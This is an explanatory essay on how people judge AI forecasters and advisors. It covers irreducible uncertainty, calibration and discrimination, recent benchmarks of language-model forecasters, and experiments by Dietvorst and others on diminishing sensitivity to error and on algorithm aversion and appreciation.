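# How people should judge the reliability of AI forecasts and advisors

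## What a reliable forecast is when the future is uncertain

An AI forecaster is an AI system that predicts what will happen, as a number or a probability. An AI advisor is an AI system that gives an answer or recommendation, which a person may accept, adjust or reject before deciding. People consult both about things nobody yet knows, which makes it hard to judge afterwards whether the forecast or advice was good. For example, an AI might tell the organiser of an open-air concert that there is a 70% chance Saturday evening will be dry. If it rains, the organiser can't easily tell whether the AI was wrong.

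If an AI gives a 70% chance of a dry evening and it rains, that evening alone can't show whether the forecast was reliable. The forecast also implied a 30% chance of rain, and events with a 30% chance happen often. An organiser who relied on the AI would have good reason to complain if most of the evenings to which it gave 70% turned out wet. But to judge that fairly, the organiser would need records of many evenings and some idea of how well anyone could have forecast them.

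### Error that nobody could have avoided

The concert forecast is a probability forecast, which gives the chance of an event. A point forecast instead gives a single value, such as a temperature of 21 degrees. Either kind can miss because the forecaster overlooked something, which is an avoidable error, or because the available information was not enough to determine the outcome. The error that remains even in the best forecast possible with the available information is called irreducible uncertainty.

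The best point forecast for the number of heads in ten flips of a fair coin is five, yet exactly five heads come up only 24.6% of the time (Makridakis and Taleb, 2009, *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*). Someone who always forecasts five is therefore wrong about three times in four, with an average error of about 1.2 heads, and no other forecast does better on average.

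Even a forecaster who knows the true chance of every event will sometimes be wrong about what happens. Suppose the true chance of dry weather is 70% on each of a hundred evenings. About thirty of them will be wet. If the forecaster has to say either "dry" or "wet", the best strategy is to say "dry" every time, which will be wrong about thirty times. Saying "wet" on thirty evenings picked at random, to match the known frequency, would be right only about 58 times. A 30% error rate is therefore the best any forecaster can expect on these evenings, and replacing the forecaster because of it would not improve the forecasts.

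For other events, 30% would be a poor forecast. A digital calendar, for example, gives the time of sunrise decades ahead without a mistake. A figure such as "85% right" therefore means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also uses the sunrise to make this point, noting that a perfect record on whether the sun will come up tomorrow impresses nobody. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares an easy question, whether Scotland will declare independence within weeks, with a harder one, whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. A forecaster who answers only questions like the first will look highly skilled, whether or not they are.

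How much uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what the forecaster knows. Makridakis and Taleb found that it rained on 50.6% of 13,648 days in Amsterdam. Someone who knew only that figure would do little better than a coin toss. Someone who also knew whether it had rained the day before, and predicted the same again, would be right 69.4% of the time. A forecast of a single number can also be far off when it rests only on an average. In their Paris data, the average temperature for 1 January over 108 years is 3.9 degrees. That is a sensible forecast for the next 1 January, but in individual years it would have missed by as much as 13 degrees.

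Makridakis and Taleb stress that, outside coins, dice and roulette wheels, nobody can look up the true chance, so nobody knows the best achievable error rate either. People can still compare a forecaster with the best rivals they can find and with a baseline, meaning a simple or freely available forecast such as a past frequency or a market price. In two large competitions covering 4,004 series of mostly economic, financial and business data, repeating the latest value gave an average error of 17.9%. The best of the five methods that Makridakis and Taleb list reduced this to 13.6%, while a statistically more sophisticated one reduced it only to 14.2%. The best method's error grew from 8.7% one period ahead to 19.2% eighteen periods ahead. Much of the remaining error looks irreducible, at least for methods that use only past values, though a method with access to other information might still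 reduce it.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the forecaster's score. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a comparison in which prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts, improved predictions of films' box-office takings by 6%. The improvement looks small because the baseline already accounted for how many screens each film was showing on and how often people had searched for it. The markets would have looked far better against the cruder guess that every film earns the average $8.1 million.

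Current AI forecasters make both avoidable and unavoidable errors. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, put 287 yes-or-no questions to systems built on eight recent models, each of which could search for material published before 1 July 2026. Even the best system's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a forecaster who answered 50% every time. Some of the remaining error was avoidable. Several models trusted a specific but unofficial report over a newer official statement, and in another case models applied one coin's production timeline to a different coin. Other errors are harder to blame on the models. Before one film opened, the published box-office forecasts all overestimated its takings, so further searching only turned up more overestimates.

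People disagree about how much of the remaining uncertainty anyone could ever remove. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, think trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting geopolitical events, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them. Evidence that AI forecasters level off near the best humans would support this view. If the systems instead keep improving well past that level, much of what looked like irreducible uncertainty was human error.

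### Calibration and discrimination

Because a single miss is weak evidence about a forecaster, probability forecasts should be judged as a set. Good forecasts have both calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have one without the other. Calibration means that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination, which the scoring literature also calls resolution, is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

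Here is an invented record of ten evenings, five of them dry, with the chance of dry weather that three forecasters gave for each.

| Evening | Outcome | Base-rate forecaster | Informed forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | Dry | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | Dry | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | Wet | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | Dry | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 6 | Wet | 50% | 20% | 1% |
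| 7 | Wet | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 8 | Dry | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 9 | Wet | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | Wet | 50% | 20% | 1% |

The base-rate forecaster knows only that half of all evenings are dry and says so every time. The calibration is perfect. The forecasts are also useless for telling one evening from another. The informed forecaster gave 80% to five evenings, of which four were dry, and 20% to five, of which one was dry, so these forecasts are calibrated and they discriminate. The overconfident forecaster splits the evenings in exactly the same way, and so discriminates just as well, but "99%" turned out to mean 80%. (Ten real forecasts would be far too few to establish any of this. The frequencies come out exact because the example is made up.)

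Suppose rain on an uncovered stage costs the organiser £10,000, and hiring a cover for £3,000 prevents the loss. Hiring the cover then saves money on average whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. An organiser who follows the base-rate forecaster hires it on all ten evenings, for £30,000. Following either of the other forecasters costs £25,000, for five covers and one evening of rain on an uncovered stage, and the £5,000 saving comes from their discrimination.

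If the price of the cover falls to £1,000, hiring it pays whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. An organiser who follows either the informed forecaster or the base-rate forecaster then hires it every evening and spends £10,000. The overconfident forecaster puts the chance of rain at 1% on five evenings. An organiser who follows that forecaster leaves the stage uncovered on those evenings, one of which is wet, and the total comes to £15,000. That organiser would have done better to follow the base-rate forecaster, who knew nothing about the particular evening.

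Two of the real systems that Wang and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also had nearly equal overall accuracy but differed in calibration. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 11 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 6 for GPT-6 Astra. A user who only wants to know which events are more likely than not might miss this difference, but someone weighing probabilities against costs, like the organiser, might notice it.

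Poor calibration is usually the easier of the two faults to fix. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to hedge toward 50%, answering perhaps 60% where 85% would be right. They correct this with a formula that pushes the probabilities toward 0% and 100%. The formula doesn't change which events are ranked as more likely, so it can't help the forecaster distinguish dry evenings from wet ones.

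### The AI forecasters and advisors now in use

Some AI forecasters are statistical models, which programmers fit to tables of past data. Meteorologists use them to forecast weather, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk, and retailers to predict demand. Machine-learning models are still being extended to forecast further ahead. In December 2026, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts announced one that gives experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead (ECMWF, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). Most of the classic psychology experiments on trust in algorithms used statistical models too, usually much simpler than these.

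The newer AI forecasters are language models that search for evidence and reason about it in words. Alur and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the example of forecasting a property's price. A statistical model can estimate next year's price from comparable properties and recent trends. But if a news article reports that the foundation of a nearby building is shifting, that information is hard to put into a table, even though any person can see that it is bad for the price. A language model can read the article and use it in the forecast.

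In the system that Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several copies of a model research the question separately. Each copy chooses its next search based on what it has just found, then gives a probability. A supervising model looks for points on which the copies disagree and runs further searches to settle them. Finally, the system corrects for hedging. It uses several copies because single runs are unstable and can miss a key fact or start from the wrong past frequency. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes simpler designs, including systems that forecast once per question and one, from the company xAI, that reports the average of eight independent forecasts.

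Startups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell specialised AI forecasting systems. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind these systems. On standard questions, the best systems are now roughly level with the best human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* and Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

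Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and in July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked FutureSearch's AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It forecast 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8, and cited 212 sources. Its reasons included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and fifty years of failed vaccine work. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three forecasts may rely on the same public evidence.

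A forecaster of this sort becomes an advisor when somebody has a decision to make. Alexander also asked the two systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause on which Alexander's allies were spending money and effort. The systems gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander did not give up on the treaty, arguing that nobody had tested such systems on questions of this kind, but admitted that this looked bad.

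### When following the advice is right

Appropriate reliance means following advice when doing so improves the expected decision and not otherwise. Overreliance is following advice that makes the expected decision worse, and underreliance is not following advice that would have improved it.

The word "expected" matters because reliance should be judged by what a person had reason to believe when deciding. The concert organiser who trusted a sound 70% forecast of dry weather and got wet may still have relied on the AI appropriately. An organiser who ignored the forecast, moved indoors and stayed dry may only have been lucky.

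How much to rely on a system also depends on the decision and the subject. In the example above, acting on the overconfident forecaster's numbers was sensible when the cover cost £3,000 but was overreliance when it cost £1,000. Wang and colleagues found that their eight models, on average, showed clear skill on health questions but scored slightly worse than a constant 50% on culture and weather. Some of these domains contained as few as 13 questions, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. Still, someone who has learned to trust a language model on drug approvals has not learned whether its weather forecasts are reliable.

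To judge how much to rely on advice, people need to find out how it turned out, and how soon they can do so varies greatly by field. Weather forecasts are the easiest to check. The chance of rain given for tomorrow can be compared with the result within two days, and a year of daily forecasts provides 365 results, enough for a user to start noticing whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. Questions about politics and business often take weeks or months to resolve. Nobody will be able to check the forecast about colds until 2040, when the system that made it will be long out of use.

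*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) observes that long-range questions offer little chance to predict, check and improve. Habits that work well in the short run may even mislead. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for next month but possibly a bad one for the next twenty years. Testers can get faster answers from a backtest, which uses questions whose answers were already known when the test was run. But a backtest can't show how well a present-day system forecasts twenty years ahead unless someone can remove the system's knowledge of the past twenty years.

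In some cases, nobody ever learns whether a forecast was right. A doctor who gives a treatment on an AI's advice sees what happens to the patient, but not what would have happened without it. Conditional forecasts have the same problem. If somebody asks how the economy will do if a certain party wins, and the party loses, there is nothing to check the forecast against. Even if the party wins, the result won't show whether it caused what followed, since it may have won because the economy was already bad. Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying to get around this with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they see what happens both with and without the change.

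## Why people prefer a chance of being exactly right to a smaller average error

Suppose two AI forecasters predict the evening temperature for a concert organiser. One is off by one degree every evening, while the other is exactly right on half of the evenings and two degrees off on the rest. Both have an average error of one degree, but in experiments people tend to prefer forecasters like the second. Some will even accept a larger average error to get more exact hits. Researchers explain this preference by diminishing sensitivity to error, which means that each further unit of error matters less to people than the one before.

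### From money losses to forecast errors

The idea comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics* (Barberis, 2012) explains that, under the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as what they have now, rather than by how much wealth it leaves them with. They also weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. For example, most people turn down a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100.

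Diminishing sensitivity is a separate part of the theory. Losing $200 feels much worse than losing $100, but losing $1,100 feels only a little worse than losing $1,000. This makes people willing to gamble to avoid a loss. They tend to prefer a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to losing $500 for certain, because the second $500 hurts less than the first. The same people usually turn cautious with gains, and take a certain $500 over a 50% chance of $1,000.

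Forecast errors resemble losses in prospect theory. If the reference point is a perfect forecast, every miss counts as a loss and there are no gains, since no forecast can do better than zero error. Loss aversion doesn't apply without gains to weigh against losses, but diminishing sensitivity does. Each additional unit of error matters less to people than the last, which makes them willing to gamble. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, argues that people will risk a bigger miss for a better chance of being exactly right.

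People may judge a forecaster's error against a reference point other than zero. Someone who expects a forecaster to miss by about three degrees might count a one-degree miss as a gain. Barberis notes that Kahneman and Tversky gave little guidance on where people set the reference point, and economists applying prospect theory still have to work this out case by case.

### A formula for the penalty

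Dietvorst illustrates the idea with the formula P(e) = e^α, where e is the size of the miss, P(e) is the penalty a person attaches to it, and α sets how fast the penalty grows. If α is 1, each unit of error adds the same penalty. If α is 2, the penalty is the squared error, which many statistical models minimise, and a miss of two units is four times as bad as a miss of one. If α is between 0 and 1, people show diminishing sensitivity, meaning each extra unit of error adds less penalty than the one before. With α at 0.5, for example, a miss of a hundred units is only ten times as bad as a miss of one.

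Of the two temperature forecasters, the steady one always misses by one degree, so its penalty is 1 whatever α is. The other has no penalty half the time and a penalty of 2^α the other half. When α is 0.5, its average penalty is half of 1.41, or about 0.71, which is lower than the steady forecaster's.

| α | Always off by 1 | Off by 0 or 2, with equal chance | Lower expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
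| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | The forecaster that is sometimes exact |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | The steady forecaster |

As α gets close to zero, the penalty becomes the same for every miss, however large, while a perfect forecast gets no penalty. Dietvorst chose this curve because it is simple and includes squared error as a special case, and doesn't claim that people's feelings follow it exactly.

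### Why uncertainty counts against the best algorithm

Diminishing sensitivity does most harm where outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a predictable part and normally distributed noise. The best possible algorithm gets the predictable part exactly right, so the noise is its only error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the forecast lands within one unit of the outcome 68% of the time. If the standard deviation is 10, it does so only 8% of the time. In both cases, nobody could do better with the same information. But in the second case, someone hoping for a near-exact answer sees the algorithm miss 92% of the time, and may wonder whether their own judgment would be more likely to come close.

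A person whose average error is larger than an algorithm's usually also has a smaller chance of being almost exactly right, but the difference can be hard to see. Suppose the algorithm's errors come only from normally distributed noise in the outcome, and the person's forecasts add errors of judgment that are just as large, independent of the noise and also normally distributed. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the person lands within one unit of the outcome 52% of the time and the algorithm 68%. If the standard deviation is 10, those rates fall to 5.6% and 8%. The gap shrinks from 16 percentage points to about 2, although the person's average error is still 41% larger than the algorithm's. Anyone who counted only near-exact hits would then need a long record to notice that the algorithm was better.

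In this example, diminishing sensitivity alone wouldn't make anyone prefer their own forecasts, because the algorithm is more likely to land within any given distance of the outcome. The person must also overrate their chance of a near-perfect answer. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed something similar in 1986, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020). He suggested that people believe algorithms are bound to err but humans are capable of perfection.

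In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) describe nine studies in which 4,820 participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's on tasks with different amounts of uncertainty. Although the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, participants became more likely to choose their own forecasts as uncertainty rose. A summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, adds that this happened even when participants recognised that the algorithm was better on average. Their choices depended more on whose forecast they thought had the better chance of being perfect.

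Other experiments in the series asked participants to compare models with each other rather than with their own judgment. When two models had the same average performance, participants preferred the one with the better chance of a perfect or near-perfect forecast, though it was also more likely to miss badly. In another experiment, participants could pay to upgrade to a better model, and they offered more for one with a higher chance of a perfect forecast than for models with the same average performance and expected earnings. A general distrust of algorithms can't explain these preferences, since all the options were models.

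The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* reports Dietvorst and Bharti's conclusion that better technology alone won't persuade people to use algorithms in uncertain fields. That follows only where even the best possible forecast would still miss widely, as it may for share prices. If an AI forecaster can improve by removing avoidable errors, it will also be nearly right more often, and people who care about near-exact answers should become more willing to use it.

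### Which number people forecast

In the 2020 experiments, people mainly chose between forecasting methods. Dietvorst's 2025 paper reports 16 further studies, about half of which test which single number people give or choose as a forecast. In one, 250 people recruited online read about a garden in which 35 flowers had bloomed, each with up to five spotted petals. They saw how many flowers had each number of spotted petals and had to predict the number on the next flower. The mean was 3.2, the median (the middle value) was 4, and the mode (the most common value) was 5.

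The best forecast depends on the goal. The mean gives the smallest average squared error, the median gives the smallest average error, and the mode gives the best chance of being exactly right. In the study, 68% of participants gave an answer within half a petal of 5. Because 4 would have been closer on average, they gave up some average accuracy for a better chance of being exactly right, whether or not they thought of it that way.

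People still preferred the mode when they didn't have to calculate the mean or the median. When Dietvorst offered them three models that predicted 3.2, 4 and 5, 61% of the choices went to 5, which was the mode, against 26% for the median and 13% for the mean. People who were better with numbers were also more likely to choose the mode. In a study about how often office workers buy lunch, 70% of people who got all three questions right on a short numeracy test predicted a mode, against 33% of those who got none right, though the second group contained only 15 people.

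The lunch study also shows that people will make forecasts far from the middle. The most common answers among 37 colleagues were zero and five days a week. When asked to predict the next colleague's answer, 61% of participants chose one of these two extremes, although a forecast of two days would have had the smallest average error.

People also want a forecast that could come true. Dietvorst showed about 500 participants the past ratings of a restaurant reviewer, who had used only whole stars in one version and only half-star values such as 3.5 in the other. Participants could predict any rating in half-star steps. In the first version 95% predicted a whole number, and in the second 86% predicted a half-star value. Diminishing sensitivity to error implies this preference, because the first unit of error bothers people most and only a forecast of a possible outcome can avoid it by being exactly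 right.

### How people rate misses of different sizes

A more direct test is to ask people how they would feel about each miss. In one study, participants imagined predicting five spotted petals and rated how happy they would be with their performance for each possible outcome. In another, they rated how happy a man called Jim would be with each outcome after betting that a die would land on 1. The table gives the average ratings of those who passed a comprehension check, on a nine-point scale where zero is neutral.

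| Size of the miss | Flower prediction | Bet on a die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.21 | 3.41 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −1.96 |
| 2 | −0.36 | −2.15 |
| 3 | −1.03 | −2.29 |
| 4 | −1.60 | −2.46 |
| 5 | −2.11 | −2.60 |

With the flowers, the first petal of error lowered the rating by about 2.5 points, and each further petal lowered it by less, down to about 0.5 for the fifth. Diminishing sensitivity predicts this pattern. The die is weaker evidence for it. Almost the whole drop comes with the first unit of error, but that is how a bet on a die works, since someone who bets on 1 loses whether the roll is a 2 or a 6.

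The averages also hide differences between people. About 28% of participants in the flower study, and about half in the die study, lowered their rating only once across the six outcomes. Nearly all of these people lowered it between a perfect prediction and a miss of one, as if every forecast were either right or wrong. Most of the others made several distinctions.

### Which models people choose when money is at stake

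Ratings have no financial consequences, so Dietvorst also let people choose which model would determine their bonus. In one study, 502 participants saw nine predictions from each of two models, along with the right answers. The first model was exactly right six times and missed by 3, 7 and 11 on the other three. The second, fitted to minimise squared error, was never exactly right, but its largest miss was 7. The bonus was $1.21 minus one cent for each unit of squared error. This averages about $1.01 for the first model and $1.07 for the second, yet 87% of participants chose the first.

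This result isn't a clean test of diminishing sensitivity, because the first model also had a smaller average error (2.3 units against 3.2). Someone who minded every unit of error equally would have preferred it too. The study does show that people don't naturally penalize errors by their square, even when their pay is based on squared error. A similar study, in which 87% again chose the model with more exact hits, has the same weakness.

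People's preference for a chance of being exactly right has limits. In a third study, one model was always off by one unit. The other was exactly right in two of ten predictions but missed by four units in four and by eight in the other four, for an average error of 4.8. Both models paid 80 cents on average. This time, 92% of participants chose the model that was always off by one.

These results are hard to explain with a single value of α. By Dietvorst's calculations, someone who follows the formula predicts five spotted petals only if α is below about 0.22, and rejects the "sometimes perfect" model only if α is above about 0.13. If one rule governed both choices, most people's α would have to lie in that narrow range. It seems more likely that people approach the two tasks differently. Many may simply name the most likely outcome when asked for a number, but pay more attention to the size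 of the errors when asked to choose a model.

The cleanest test of this preference used two models with the same average error. Dietvorst told 501 participants about a "number machine" that turned three inputs into one output. The hidden formula was a weighted sum of the inputs, with one unit added or subtracted at random. Participants made 20 practice predictions, and after each one they saw a statistical model's prediction and the right answer. For half of them, the model left out the random unit, so it was always off by one. For the others, the model's prediction included a guess at the random unit, so it was exactly right half the time and off by two the other half. Participants then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine a bonus of $1, minus ten cents for each unit of error.

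Both models had an expected bonus of 90 cents, but 36% of participants used the model that was always off by one, while 51% used the one that was sometimes exact. The models differed only in how their errors were spread, so the 15-point gap is good evidence that people care about the spread.

Diminishing sensitivity explains only part of the reluctance. Participants' predictions in the practice rounds were off by 1.77 units on average, and only 11 of the 501 beat the model. Yet 49% of those offered a model that was exactly right half the time preferred their own judgment. Some may have expected to improve, or enjoyed making the prediction themselves. Others may have lost faith in the model after seeing it err, a reaction known as algorithm aversion.

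### How far these findings reach

The participants in Dietvorst's main 2025 studies all did short online tasks for small payments. A hospital manager who has used the same forecasts for years might react differently. Research on prospect theory doesn't settle whether they would. Barberis cites evidence that the theory still describes people well when the stakes are large, as on television game shows, but describes experienced traders less well.

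Dietvorst also designed the tasks so that the candidate forecasts would differ, but in many real cases they coincide. If the possible temperatures for Saturday form a symmetrical curve peaking at 21 degrees, then 21 is the mean, the median and the mode, and a person with any of the α values above would want the same forecast. The conflict becomes serious when outcomes are lopsided, as with flight delays, or cluster at two extremes, as with the office lunches. The conflict could also fade when people think about many forecasts at once. Someone choosing a system for a thousand deliveries may care more about the average than someone waiting for one parcel, but Dietvorst tested only single predictions.

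None of these experiments used a language model. In the 2025 studies, participants knew the systems only as a statistical model or by labels such as "model A" or "model X". Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might be more forgiving of machine-learning systems, because a system that can learn seems more likely to become near-perfect. This was a guess that Dietvorst hadn't tested. If it is right, people may give a new AI forecaster credit for accuracy it hasn't yet shown.

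Another limit is that the studies concern point forecasts, whereas many AI forecasters give probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a dry evening is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% is never exactly right, because the forecast is 30 points away from the outcome on dry evenings and 70 points away on wet ones. A forecaster who says 100% is exactly right on seven evenings in ten. If people applied the formula to these distances with α at 0.5, the honest forecaster would have an expected penalty of 0.63 and the overconfident one 0.30. The overconfident forecaster would also win with α at 1, with a penalty of 0.30 against 0.42, but would lose if people squared the errors. These experiments don't show whether people judge probabilities this way.

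Adding a range to a point forecast may reduce the problem. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave people an advisor's numerical forecast with or without a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the outcome. In all but one of their studies, people were more likely to choose the advisor's forecast over their own when it came with the interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. This may be because a range is more likely to be right than a single number.

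Not every study has found diminishing sensitivity. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* reports a representative survey about automated decisions in fields such as credit scoring and predicting reoffending. It found no sign that each additional error mattered less to people, and no link between their taste for risk and the errors they would accept. But the survey asked how many wrong decisions people would tolerate, not how they felt about one forecast missing by more or less. Someone could mind the tenth wrongly refused loan as much as the first and still see little difference between a forecast that is 20 degrees out and one that is 22 degrees out.

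Even where people clearly show this preference, its cause is uncertain. They may be less sensitive to differences between large errors, much as they notice a small added weight in an empty bag but not in a full one. They may remember past forecasts only as right, close or wrong. School tests and competitions may have taught them that only top answers count. Or they may assume that someone who asks for a prediction wants the most likely outcome. Dietvorst thinks several of these causes work together. Memory can't explain the happiness ratings, for instance, because participants rated each miss while looking at it. And participants are unlikely to misunderstand what the experimenter wants when a bonus rule states it.

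Performance goals might produce similar behaviour. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst suggests that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets their target, when they should ask whether it beats the human.

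If goals are the main cause, telling people how well any forecaster could do on the task should help, because they could then set a realistic target. If people simply feel large errors less sharply, that information may change little.

### When the preference is a mistake

Preferring exact hits is reasonable when a near miss is worth nothing. A bet on the exact score of a football match pays nothing whether the forecast is off by one goal or five, so the best forecast for that bet is the most likely score. It is also not irrational to want exact hits when a forecast has no practical consequences, as when friends guess an election result for fun.

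This preference becomes a mistake when costs grow with the size of the error. Suppose the concert organiser orders meals according to a forecast of attendance, and every meal too many or too few costs £5. One forecaster is always off by 100 people, which costs £500 per concert. Another is exactly right half of the time and off by 300 the other half, which costs £750 on average. With α at 0.5, the steady forecaster has an average penalty of 10 and the erratic one 8.7. An organiser who chose the lower penalty would pick the erratic forecaster and pay £250 more per concert on average.

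In some decisions, the harm from an error grows faster than the error itself. A town can usually cope if a river rises slightly higher than forecast, but if it rises two metres higher, the water may come over the wall. In such cases, a forecaster who is rarely exactly right but never far off is much safer. Similarly, Barberis writes that people facing a loss of much of their wealth become more sensitive to further losses. People might also become more careful about forecast errors that could ruin them, but Dietvorst's experiments couldn't show this because they paid bonuses of only about a dollar.

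People can also make this mistake when choosing between a person and an algorithm. A manager who overrides a good forecast of next quarter's demand, hoping to get it exactly right, will on average place orders that are further off. Occasionally the manager will predict demand exactly, and may remember that quarter better than the others.

### Whether to build models that suit the preference

Dietvorst argues that developers should find out which kinds of error users mind, rather than minimise squared error just because it is traditional or the default in their software. The number machine experiment supports this argument because more people used the model that was sometimes exact, and those who did probably earned more than they would have alone. In the bonus round, participants' own predictions were off by 1.67 units and the model's by 0.96, a difference worth about seven cents. But the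 share of participants who used the model was only 15 percentage points higher, so the average gain across everyone was about one cent.

That gain also depended on the payment rule. The more popular model was the steady one with an uninformative random guess added, which doubled the expected squared error from 1 to 2. Because the bonus fell by ten cents for every unit of error, the guess didn't change users' average bonus. If the bonus had fallen disproportionately more for larger errors, the guess would have hurt everyone who was willing to use the steady model anyway. Dietvorst leaves open which penalty a model should minimise when users' preferences conflict with the practical consequences. When someone is relying on the forecast to make a decision, the consequences seem the better guide, because the user will bear them.

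Some changes make a forecast more likely to be exactly right while adding much less to its average error. Forecasting that a team will win by 3 points instead of 2.48 moves the forecast by about half a point, and 3 is a margin that can occur. Dietvorst notes that in American football, a 3-point margin is also much more common than a 2-point margin. A developer can keep the original model for calculating costs and show users the most likely outcome beside its average forecast.

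If the display has room for only one number, the label should make clear whether it is, for example, the mean or the most common value. In the United States in 2015, the mean age at death was 78.9 years, but the most common age was 87. Someone who asks an AI how long people live and gets the answer "79" may well assume that is the most common age. Neither figure is enough for someone working out how long their savings must last, because the worse mistake is to outlive the money, and neither shows how likely that is.

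## How trust changes when people see an AI make mistakes

Anyone who uses an AI forecaster for long enough will see it make mistakes. In some experiments on algorithm aversion, people became less willing to use a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even though it predicted more accurately than they did. Other researchers have found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the people who showed appreciation had usually not seen the algorithm make a mistake.

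### Losing confidence in the better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model. In their first experiment, 361 participants played business school admissions officers. They had to predict past students' class rank using details from the students' applications. The model used the same information.

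One group first made 15 forecasts and saw the right answers. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third did both, and a control group did neither. All participants then bet their bonus on either their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer.

Neither the model nor the participants forecast very accurately. Among participants who saw both sets of forecasts, the model's average error was 23 percentiles and the participants' was 27. The model's forecasts were still worth more, with an average bonus of $1.78 against $1.38 for the participants' own. In a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, the model's average error was about half the participants'.

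In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Across the studies, they chose the human most of the time. Seeing the human's errors didn't significantly reduce bets on the human, although those errors were larger. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had watched the model do better, but even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. (In the smaller of the two airline experiments, this last difference could have been chance.)

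Diminishing sensitivity to error doesn't fully explain why people are less willing to bet on a model after seeing its forecasts. In every group that Dietvorst and colleagues asked, participants thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. In the largest experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who hadn't seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

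Losing some confidence was reasonable, because people had expected far too much. In the control group of that experiment, participants thought on average that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it could get only 6 right. People who had seen both forecasters estimated about 16, which was still too high but closer. They expected to get only about 9 right themselves. Seeing the forecasts had made their beliefs more accurate, but it also made them less willing to bet on the model, even though they still expected it to do better than they would.

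One possible reason is that people see an algorithm's mistakes as permanent. Participants rated the model as better at weighing information consistently, but thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may forgive a person's error as part of learning, but see the same error by a model as a sign that it will always get such cases wrong.

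### Giving an algorithm's advice more weight

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) measured how far people moved toward advice, rather than which forecaster they chose. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read advice that it was 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The number was actually that average for both groups, and it was almost exactly right.

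The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight of 45%. That was the average weight when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. When it was attributed to people, the average was 30%, which would move the same person to 149.

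The difference also appeared in tasks that depend more on taste. When participants predicted the chart positions of songs, they gave advice a weight of 37% if it came from an algorithm and 21% if it came from people. When they predicted how attractive and funny somebody would find a potential date, the weights were 38% for the algorithm and 26% for people. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

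The word "algorithm" may simply have suggested good advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combined 129 datasets, found that people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. This gap is about as large as the one in the photograph experiment.

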